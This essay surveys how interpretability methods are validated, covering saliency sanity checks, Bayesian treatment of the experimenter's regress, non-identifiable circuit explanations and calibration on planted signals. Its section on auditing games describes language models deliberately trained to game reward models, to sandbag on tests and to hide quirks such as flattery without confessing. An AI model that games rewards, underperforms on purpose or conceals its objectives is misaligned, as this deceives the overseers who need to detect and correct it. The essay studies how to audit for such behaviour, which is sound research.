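When there is no known correct answer to check against, people tend to judge a method by whether its output makes sense. In the 2020 workshop paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt argue that this habit had led to "illusory progress". Saliency maps are one of their two main cases. Some popular methods draw outlines more or less regardless of what the network has learned, even when its weights are random. A map that picks out a cat's outline still looks right to people, who also notice outlines. Morcos and Leavitt write that such methods gave researchers "the answer we wanted to hear". Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people who saw the maps predicted a network's behaviour no better than people who did not, and Alqaraawi and colleagues found only a weak improvement.

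Their other case is the single neuron. Radford and colleagues found a neuron in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed it, the network's ability to label sentiment barely changed, so the neuron's activity alone did not show how the network judges sentiment. Removal is a limited test, because the rest of the network had learned to work with the neuron in place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class of input. The networks mostly still worked without such neurons, and some performed better.

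These examples are old, but the habit persists. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. They found that 44.1% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and the same share said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. In response to another question, 23.5% said they had either not tested whether the explanation was faithful to the model or had just assumed that it was. The sample is small, and most respondents used methods that score inputs, so the survey is weaker evidence about people who study circuits. The published literature looks somewhat better. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers from 2023 and 2024, and 56% of them claimed to test faithfulness.

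Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge is an especially poor test because a network may solve a problem in a way that no expert would. An expert on fish might well reject a saliency map that highlighted the fisherman's fingers, even if the model relied on them. Rawal and colleagues complain that researchers often call an explanation of an image good if it selects the "correct" region, whether or not the model used that region. By that standard, a sound method would do worst where it had found something surprising.

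However, Collins's premise that no other sign of a working method exists is too strong, as Morcos and Leavitt's remedy shows. They want researchers to turn explanations into predictions that could fail. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function" is not such a prediction, because nobody knows what would count against it. Showing that some neurons are selective is a little better, but those neurons might not matter to how the network functions.

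In the strongest intervention experiments, researchers predict how much damage each intervention should do. If a network depends on individual neurons that detect curves, removing one should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective it is for curves. If the network depends on directions spread across many neurons, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons. Researchers can measure accuracy on round objects without first agreeing on how the network recognises them. A defender of the losing explanation could still say that ablation had put the network into an unnatural state, but other researchers could test that claim too.

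Of the three kinds of dispute, the regress therefore mainly affects those about whether the method is reliable. Rerunning the experiment usually settles a dispute about a number, and two people who disagree about whether features are real may both trust the method, so neither dispute is circular. A dispute becomes circular when researchers doubt the method and have no test of it that they accept independently of the disputed result.

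### The regress in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, shows how the circle can trap careful people. Suppose that a tool searches a network for a feature. A sound tool reports the feature with probability 0.9 if it exists and 0.05 if it doesn't. An unsound tool reports it with probability 0.3 either way. Two researchers both give even odds that the tool is sound, but the believer is 90% sure that the feature exists and the sceptic only 20%.

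The tool finds nothing. The believer multiplies her prior belief in each possibility by the chance of a null result if that possibility is true:

| Possibility | Prior belief | Chance of a null result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature real, tool sound | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.0450 |
| Feature real, tool unsound | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.3150 |
| Feature not real, tool sound | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Feature not real, tool unsound | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.0350 |

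The products add up to 0.4425. The two rows in which the feature is real add up to 0.36, so her belief in the feature falls only to 0.36/0.4425, or about 0.81. The two rows in which the tool is sound add up to 0.0925, so her trust in the tool drops from 0.5 to about 0.21. The same calculation for the sceptic leaves his trust in the tool at about 0.53 and lowers his belief in the feature to about 0.11. She mostly blames the tool, while he sees roughly the result he expected.

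Each judges the tool partly by whether it agrees with what they already thought, so if the tool had found the feature, their trust in it would have moved the other way, to about 0.73 for her and 0.42 for him.

If both had first accepted a calibration that put the probability of a sound tool at 0.95, the same null result would lower the believer's probability for the feature from 0.9 to about 0.56. She would still think the feature slightly more likely than not, but she could no longer conclude that the tool was probably at fault.

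*Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) gives the example of a pregnancy test, whose reliability people can eventually check against definite results. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulations to compare judging evidence by such outcomes with judging it by expectations. Before the calibration, the believer and the sceptic can judge the evidence only by their expectations.

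More null results would help if they were independent. After ten, the believer's probability that the feature exists would fall to about 0.29, because an unsound tool that reports a find 30% of the time would rarely find nothing ten times in a row. In this example, the regress delays agreement but does not prevent it. Running the same program on the same network again would not help, because it is not an independent test. The result also depends on how unsound tools behave. If an unsound tool never finds anything, ten null results leave the believer's probability at about 0.85.

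### Confirmation bias is a different problem

These two researchers apply the same rule correctly to the same evidence, so neither is biased. If they swapped starting beliefs, they would swap conclusions. Confirmation bias is a fault in how someone gathers or weighs evidence, such as picking the best-looking saliency maps for a paper. Morcos and Leavitt warn that inspecting pictures by eye invites this bias, and compare the practice to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in inkblots.

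In a well-known case from physics, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. They stopped looking for errors when they got the value of 1 that their model predicted. Other physicists solved the problem with more care and repetition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they repeated the measurement many times and agreed on a value that contradicted the theory.

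An interpretability researcher can guard against bias in similar ways, for example by fixing the analysis in advance or having someone label features without knowing which network they came from. These precautions would make the null result in the example more trustworthy as a measurement, but the believer still would not know whether the tool can detect the feature.

### When several explanations pass every test

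Researchers may also trust all their tests and find that several incompatible explanations pass. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two studies of the same algorithmic task, one by Chughtai and colleagues and the other by Stander and colleagues. Both produced apparently valid explanations of the same model, but the two mechanisms are inconsistent. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, an explanation is non-identifiable if the accepted criteria cannot distinguish it from rival explanations.

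Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their first example network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" has different intermediate steps from "A without B, or B without A". A full explanation has to include which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

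The team ran every circuit in the network with everything else removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for groups of neurons that responded to patching as the algorithm's steps would. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

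The counts exaggerate the variety somewhat, because circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately. But the network also passed as a perfect implementation of two different algorithms, which is harder to dismiss. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

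It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models, where nobody could carry out such a search. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so a network that performs many tasks may also have fewer. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

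One response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it seems odd to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a longer list of virtues, one of which is being hard to vary. They score an explanation E by

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. An explanation that someone could easily patch to fit awkward data would do badly. But they accept that different measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently, so two researchers could both use the formula honestly and choose different winners.

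Another response is to accept more than one explanation of the same network. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the same motions with different basic quantities, and physicists use both. This approach seems reasonable for someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but it will not satisfy someone who wants to know which steps the network carries out.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. To test whether a network does this, a researcher needs a map between its activations and the algorithm's variables. She uses the map to patch part of the activations, makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm, and checks whether the outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy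 is the share of replacements for which the outputs agree.

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which amounts to assuming that features are directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. Their proof relies on some fairly mild assumptions, mainly that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and that each layer can be set to produce any desired output. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute what the algorithm would do from the information in the layer and select activations that produce that answer, so the researcher would be crediting the network with computation done by the map.

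Such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to pick the right one. With flexible maps, the score reached 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

Sutter and colleagues also studied a small network that compares two pairs of inputs and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. With linear maps, scores for two candidate algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the relevant information. With flexible maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. A third algorithm stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the flexible one was too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists,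 but researchers may still fail to find it.

Testing on new data exposes some of these false matches. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. A map that captured the model's real method should have worked on the new names too.

Linear maps also gave more believable results. As a model with 410 million parameters learned the task, the score for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to conclude that the model stores its features as directions, but they say they cannot justify this formally, and they ask what such methods can show about an assumption the methods rely on. Non-identifiability therefore leads back to the regress. Researchers can rule out the absurd matches by allowing only linear maps, but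 to defend that rule they need evidence about how networks store features that does not come from linear maps.

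## Testing a method where the answer is known

Two people who disagree about what a network contains may still agree about what a method should find in a network built with a known mechanism. Calibration, which means testing the method on such a network, relies on that agreement. Both sides can learn something about the method without conceding anything about the disputed finding.

The usual objection is that the planted signal may not resemble the real one, as Collins said of the electrical pulses in the Weber dispute. Logic alone cannot remove this objection, but its force varies. In the earlier example, a null result lowered the believer's confidence in a feature from 0.9 to about 0.81 without a calibration, and to about 0.56 with one she fully accepted. If she thinks there is only an even chance that natural features behave like planted ones, her trust in the tool is halfway between 0.5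 and 0.95, and the null result lowers her confidence in the feature to about 0.73. Her doubt about the planted signal therefore removes about two thirds of the calibration's effect.

### LIGO's secret signal

LIGO's detectors, at Hanford in Washington state and Livingston in Louisiana, use lasers to measure tiny movements of hanging mirrors. Between July 2009 and October 2010, LIGO searched for gravitational waves together with Virgo, a similar detector in Italy. The analysts agreed in advance that a few chosen colleagues could secretly fake a signal by moving the mirrors, which is called a blind injection. According to LIGO, these colleagues could inject no signals, one or several, and they sealed the answer in an envelope. Since there might be no injection at all, the analysts couldn't safely dismiss a promising event as a fake.

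On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded a rising "chirp" like the one physicists expected from two stars or black holes spiralling together. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, one analyst compares the work that followed to bidding on a $100 million painting that might be a forgery.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how analysts tested whether noise could explain the candidate event. They used Weber's technique of delaying one detector's record. With a hundred delays, they could establish only that noise would produce such an event less than once in 23 years. They then tried every multiple of five seconds on four months of data, equivalent to 200,000 years of observation. Five coincidences were at least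 as strong as the candidate, and all five paired the candidate's signal at Hanford with a burst of noise at Livingston. The analysts kept these five in the count, which made the event look less significant. After allowing for the six categories of event they had searched, they estimated that noise would produce such an event once in 7,000 years.

They also had to explain a loud glitch at Livingston nine seconds before the end of the chirp. Glitches of this type appeared 10 to 30 times a day. The chirp took less than four seconds to sweep through the detector's sensitive range, so it did not overlap with the glitch, and a reanalysis with the glitch removed suggested that the two were unrelated.

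The collaborations drafted a discovery paper, an independent committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011 they opened the envelope in front of about 300 people in Arcadia, California, and learned that the Big Dog signal was fake.

An openly announced push on the mirrors would have shown that the instrument responded. Keeping the push secret also tested whether analysts would notice a signal, rule out other causes and agree with one another. The analysts had favoured two black holes in Canis Major, but when the envelope was opened, they learned that the injected signal simulated a neutron star and a black hole somewhere else. Within hours people had found two bugs in the injection software, an outdated model of the wave and a sign error at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these, they recovered the right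 answers. Anyone could see the bugs in the code, which matters because defenders of a bad method could also blame the answer key.

Finding one strong signal reveals little about how often a search would miss weaker ones. To measure that, Abadie and colleagues added many simulated signals to the recorded data and counted how many the search recovered at each distance. They found nothing once the Big Dog was removed, but because they knew what the search could detect, they could still put an upper limit on how common such mergers are.

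People can mistake realistic surrogates for discoveries. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, ran modern software on LIGO's old data and found an apparent merger of two neutron stars from June 2007. By their estimate, noise would produce something as convincing less than once in a billion years. No public or internal list recorded an injected test signal at that time. They then found the same signal in the control channel for one of the mirrors, and concluded that somebody had made a faulty blind injection and never documented it. They needed this separate record of what had moved the mirrors because they couldn't have identified the injection for certain from the main data.

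### The detection of 2015

When both LIGO detectors recorded a chirp on 14 September 2015, the obvious worry was that the signal was another fake. According to a LIGO instrument report, staff soon established that it was not an intentional injection, blind or otherwise. They also checked the timing records and the code running on the detectors. LIGO announced the discovery the following February, and physicists accepted it quickly.

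The rehearsal probably helped, because the analysts had already practised estimating the false alarm rate, looking for instrumental causes and agreeing on a paper. But the real signal was also strong, two distant sites had recorded it, and it looked like something general relativity predicted, none of which was due to the practice.

Collins's objection applied to the Big Dog too, since the injected wave came from theory and a real one might have looked different. LIGO warned after the exercise that the first real signal could be a burst from a collapsing star, or something nobody had anticipated. It turned out to be a merger, much like the rehearsal. There was also good reason to accept a push on the mirrors as a surrogate for a wave, because general relativity specifies what a passing wave does to hanging mirrors, and precise timing of pairs of orbiting stars had already given strong indirect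 evidence that the waves exist. Interpretability researchers have no comparable theory of what ordinary training puts into a network, so they have to defend each surrogate in some other way.

### Networks built to order

The cleanest surrogate is a network built directly from a known program instead of trained. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The program might sort a list or check whether brackets match. Because the compiler assigns each step to a particular place in the network, the researcher knows exactly which parts a correct circuit should include.

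Compiled networks also lack superposition, because each variable gets its own directions in the activations. A method that fails on a Tracr network has probably failed an easy test, but success shows little about whether it can separate overlapping features. Lindner and colleagues partly addressed this by using training to compress compiled networks into fewer dimensions.

InterpBench, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), is a collection of networks, each trained to implement a chosen algorithm. The researchers assign each step of the algorithm to a part of the network, then train the network so that patching that part has the same effect as changing the step. They also penalise any influence from parts outside the intended circuit. The weights look more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's do. One of the planted circuits performs the same kind of task as the example about Juana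 and the mango.

Ordinary training has no such penalty, so natural circuits may be spread out and redundant in ways that InterpBench's are not. Patching defines the planted circuit, and many methods for finding circuits also use patching, so the benchmark may favor those methods. The planted circuit may also not be the only correct answer, since Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for tiny networks.

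Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined planted and natural cases in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers four tasks and five models. It compares methods for finding circuits and, separately, methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated the effect of patching each connection or learned which connections to keep. The best method for locating variables was a supervised one, in which the researcher specifies an algorithm and searches for directions that behave like its variables. SAE features did no better than plain neurons at this second task.

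Most of MIB's models are ordinary language models, which reduces the worry about surrogates. But nobody knows the true circuits in those models, and researchers have so far rarely known them for any natural network. So MIB has to score a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, and several incompatible circuits may do that.

### Auditing games

An auditing game resembles LIGO's exercise more closely. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and other people try to discover what it is. Researchers call a model altered in this way a model organism.

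Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders developers use in training, by exploiting their supposed biases. For example, it had learned that graders give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts and did not find the objective.

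SAEs were among the tools the successful teams used, but this is only modest evidence that SAEs help. Those teams could also search the training data, which an outside auditor of a commercial model usually cannot do, and some used clever prompting. Four teams and one model are too few to separate the effect of the SAEs from that of other factors.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a harder game, in which a single team examined ten models for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. The team could not identify the sandbagging models from their outputs alone. SAEs, probes and some other techniques looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The paper rightly treats this as weak evidence that the same techniques would have worked in the blind game. It also notes that a team cannot play again after learning the answer, so a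 game with one team gives no detection rate.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got around that limit by replacing the human team with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

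The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Its best tools did not look inside the model. One of these had a second AI write many unfinished texts for the model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Tools that used the model's internals helped on some models and hurt on others. On the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, five such tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the same tools than with chat alone.

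These scores measure the tool and its user together. On a model that cheated at programming tests, the SAE produced a useful clue, features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A low score therefore does not show that the tool's output was wrong. But some tools did produce misleading evidence. Steering a model towards "honesty", by adding a direction to its activations, often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

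### One behaviour planted in several ways

Sheshadri and colleagues varied their training methods because they did not know which would best imitate a future model that went wrong on its own. The resulting groups of models differed widely in difficulty. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest group and 22.2% with the hardest.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the surrogate objection directly. They trained 61 versions of two small language models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the military came up. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also made 96 copies by distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the answers of one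 that already has the quirk.

One tool they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its accuracy depended heavily on how the quirk had got there:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Average accuracy of the oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods together | 41.1% |
| Distilled from a model trained on example chats | 28.9% |
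| Distilled from a model trained on documents about the quirk | 21.7% |
| Direct training, with the quirk worked into the developers' original preference data | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

The fourth row probably matters most. Szablewski and colleagues altered data that the developers had used late in the model's training, to approximate how a quirk might arise if the original data happened to favour it. This was the most natural of their surrogates and among the hardest to read. Luck in training does not seem to explain the differences, because shuffling the order of the data barely changed the scores, at least for the cake quirk. The models were small and the quirks harmless, so results might differ for larger models with more worrying habits. Still, a method's score on one kind of model organism is a poor guide to its score on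 another, even when the two behave alike.

*Pando* (2026) uses models that contain a planted decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no rules for choices such as whether to buy a car, so the researchers know exactly which facts should matter. *Pando* accepts that this sacrifices some realism, but argues that failures are still informative because a method that struggles in a simple and favourable setting is unlikely to cope with a real audit. This argument seems to assume that artificial models are easier to read than natural ones, which may not always be true.

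Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give a reason to doubt that the setting is favourable. They found that *Pando*'s training had damaged the models. On average the models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for general chat, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method and ran nine interpretability tools on both versions. Results for one of the tools, the logit lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network directly into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Some of the tool's earlier failures may therefore have come from damage to the model.

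Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, where the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). But in their own medical models, trained to have demographic biases, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. Models with a racial bias revealed more when they had kept more medical knowledge, while models with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their chat ability. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that realism caused the differences. But they suggest that an unrealistic surrogate can make a method look either better or worse than it is, so a reader cannot correct for it by lowering every benchmark score by a fixed amount.

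### Testing the scores themselves

Researchers who design SAEs depend on another set of instruments, the scores they use to compare SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested whether six of these scores from SAEBench, the standard collection, were stable, agreed with a known answer and distinguished between SAEs.

Chanin measured stability by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of those scores, the difference between two SAEs scored once each has a standard deviation of s√2. With only five reruns to estimate s, a difference has to exceed

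2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before it is significant at the usual 95% level. For the steadiest score, which trains simple probes on an SAE's features across 113 datasets, that threshold can be as low as 0.004. For a score called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), it can be as high as 0.086. SCR starts with a probe that has learned to confuse, say, profession with gender. It then removes the SAE's gender features and measures how much of the confusion disappears.

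Chanin tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, as Korznikov and colleagues had done. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on activations made by adding together directions from a list of 16,384, then measured how closely each SAE's dictionary matched the true directions and whether closer matches got better scores. Probing did reasonably well, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 for features the SAEs could be expected to learn. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which tests whether removing the features for one concept leaves related concepts alone, had almost no correlation with the closeness of the match at its standard setting. On SCR, a perfect dictionary that Chanin built from the true directions scored lower than 11 of the 35 imperfect ones. When SCR removed 500 features at a time, its correlation with the closeness of the match was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

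Chanin then trained SAEs on a real language model and scored them during training. With 500 features removed, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four variants of one design three times each, and only seven of 34 measures found differences between the variants that chance could not easily explain. Four of those seven measured how well the SAE reproduced the activations, which was never in dispute. On several of the other measures, a different variant won in each of the three rounds of training. A researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a "best" design largely by luck, and others might then have built on that choice.

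The artificial data in this audit are also a surrogate, built on the same disputed assumption as SAEs, that activations are sparse sums of directions. This casts more doubt on the passing results than on the failures. TPP and SCR are hard to defend because they penalise a perfect dictionary even in the setting SAEs were designed for, and they also performed poorly on a real model. Chanin's advice to stop using them seems right. The probing score passed, but Chanin acknowledges that nobody can be certain it measures the right thing in a language model.

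### What would show that success transfers

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on the same behaviour planted in many different ways. If a method kept working as the planting came to resemble ordinary training more closely, the surrogate objection would be much weaker, because a sceptic would have to explain why the method should fail only when ordinary training produced the behaviour. The evidence so far suggests that several tools do not keep working. The test would also show which methods are worth trying on natural models, even if none does well on every surrogate.

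Stronger evidence would come from behaviours that nobody planted. An auditor could examine an ordinary model blind, report an unexpected habit and predict which prompts will bring it out. Another group could then test the prediction without using the auditor's tools. Where the training data are public, as they are for one of Szablewski and colleagues' two base models, the group could also search the data for the cause. Sheshadri and colleagues list as a complication that their agents may have found quirks the original model already had, which makes the games harder to score. Such quirks arise in ordinary training, so a collection of them, each confirmed independently, would let researchers check whether the tools that are best at finding planted behaviours are also best at finding natural ones.

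## Control tests in which a method should find nothing

In a null test, a researcher runs a method on material where a sound method should find nothing. This requires less agreement than calibration, because both sides only have to accept that the signal is absent, not that a planted signal resembles the one in dispute. Weber unintentionally ran and failed a null test when he reported coincidences between records made four hours apart. Physicists could see that something was wrong without knowing what a gravitational wave looks like.

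The believer and the sceptic from the earlier example disagreed about whether a feature existed, so the same null result taught them different things about the tool. Suppose they now run the tool on a network that both accept does not contain the feature. A sound tool reports it there with probability 0.05 and an unsound one with probability 0.3. If the tool does report the feature, each of them lowers their trust in it from 0.5 to

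(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30) ≈ 0.14

The calculation does not depend on their opinions about the disputed network. If the tool finds nothing, their trust in it rises only to about 0.58, because an unsound tool would usually find nothing either. Null tests are therefore much better at exposing bad methods than at certifying good ones, since even a tool that never reported anything would pass every time.

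### A missing prism and a dead salmon

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He detected the rays by eye, as a slight brightening of a faint spark or a glowing screen in a dark room. Many other scientists, most of them French, soon reported seeing them too. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood watched a demonstration at Blondlot's laboratory in which an aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer still found the bands of the spectrum in the same places.

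Wood did not need to persuade Blondlot of any theory about N-rays, because Blondlot already held that the prism produced the spectrum, so the bands should have vanished without it. The trick showed that people reported the bands whether or not there was anything to see, though it did not prove that N-rays did not exist.

The neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues did something similar in 2009 with a dead salmon. They put it in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond. The analysis tested many small volumes of brain separately without correcting for the number of tests, although statisticians already had ways to do so. If a scan has 10,000 such volumes and each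 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking active by accident, about ten will look active even if the animal is dead.

In interpretability, the usual equivalent of the salmon test is to apply a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Researchers have argued for years about how much there is to find in such a network.

### Saliency maps of randomised networks

In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a workshop paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer. At each stage they drew saliency maps and compared them with the originals using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A map that shows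 what a network has learned should change when the learning is destroyed, but several kinds of map changed surprisingly little.

Two other researchers at Google, who had helped to invent one of the methods under attack, replied in June. That method, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline, usually a black one, and gives pixel i the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average rate at which the output changes with pixel i)

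where x is the image and x′ the baseline. A pixel that is black in the image gets a score of exactly zero from any network, trained or not. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, are black. Two maps of the same digit therefore agree about most pixels before the network has had any influence. Adebayo and colleagues had also ignored the signs of the scores, so that a pixel counting for the answer looked the same as one counting against it.

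When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero as they randomised the network. When they ignored the signs but left out the black pixels, it dropped sharply and levelled off at about 0.4, which is roughly the correlation between the results of multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. They claimed only that the experiment had not shown saliency maps to be untrustworthy, not that they had shown the maps to be trustworthy.

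This dispute about a measured number was mostly over within the year. The full-length paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), gave results with and without the signs of the attributions. With signs, the correlation for integrated gradients on a large image-classification network fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Sundararajan and Taly had already conceded that people look at the pictures and not at the numbers.

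The gradient, the simplest saliency map, shows how fast the output changes with each pixel, and it passed the test. Guided backpropagation does the same calculation but discards negative values at each step, and it produces much crisper pictures. It failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that doesn't use a network.

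In a second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained networks on digits with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for the network's answer. The paper argues that if somebody assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have been explaining the diagnoses.

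### A dispute about the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned whether the maps should have changed. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. If so, the correct map for the random network resembles the correct map for the trained one, and a good method would fail the test.

They therefore invented tasks in which the two correct maps should differ. In one, they put a digit and a shape in the same picture and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they paired photographs from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the item from the first group. The plain gradient passed, and so did guided backpropagation, which now gave different maps for trained and random networks and highlighted the espresso.

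This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network. It is less reassuring for people who use the method on ordinary photographs, where the maps did stay the same. Yona and Greenfeld were more worried that the test had become too easy, because a test that both methods pass gives no reason to prefer either. They also designed their tasks so that they knew the right answer, which makes their experiment partly a calibration.

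Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test rewards noise. One common measure of the similarity between maps A and B includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are random speckle, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. The test counts low similarity as success, so meaningless speckle gets an almost perfect score. Plain gradient maps are notoriously speckled, which may be part of the reason they did well.

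Binder and colleagues' other objection is to randomising layers from the top down. Suppose the lower layers of a network do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake. The upper layers then cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank whether those upper layers are trained or random. Binder and colleagues conclude that some similarity between the maps is to be expected, and that only a less faithful map could avoid it. That seems right for partly randomised networks, but it does not explain why guided backpropagation gave the same maps when every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld's argument might explain that result.

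As further evidence, they used the common test that changes the inputs an explanation ranks highest, in this case by covering parts of the image. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, nearly the reverse of the earlier verdict. But the winner can depend on what fills the covered parts. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs with different fillings, such as black, noise or the average colour, and the ranking changed with the filling. They also proved that this happens even in a network that is a single weighted sum. There, integrated gradients is among the best possible methods and the plain gradient is not if the filling is zero, but random noise reverses this.

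A related test starts from a blank image and adds the important pixels back. It gave steadier rankings, but most of its score came from images so unnatural that the network's response to them may mean little. Picard and colleagues propose filling the missing pixels with values computed from the network under study, which makes the test depend on another method.

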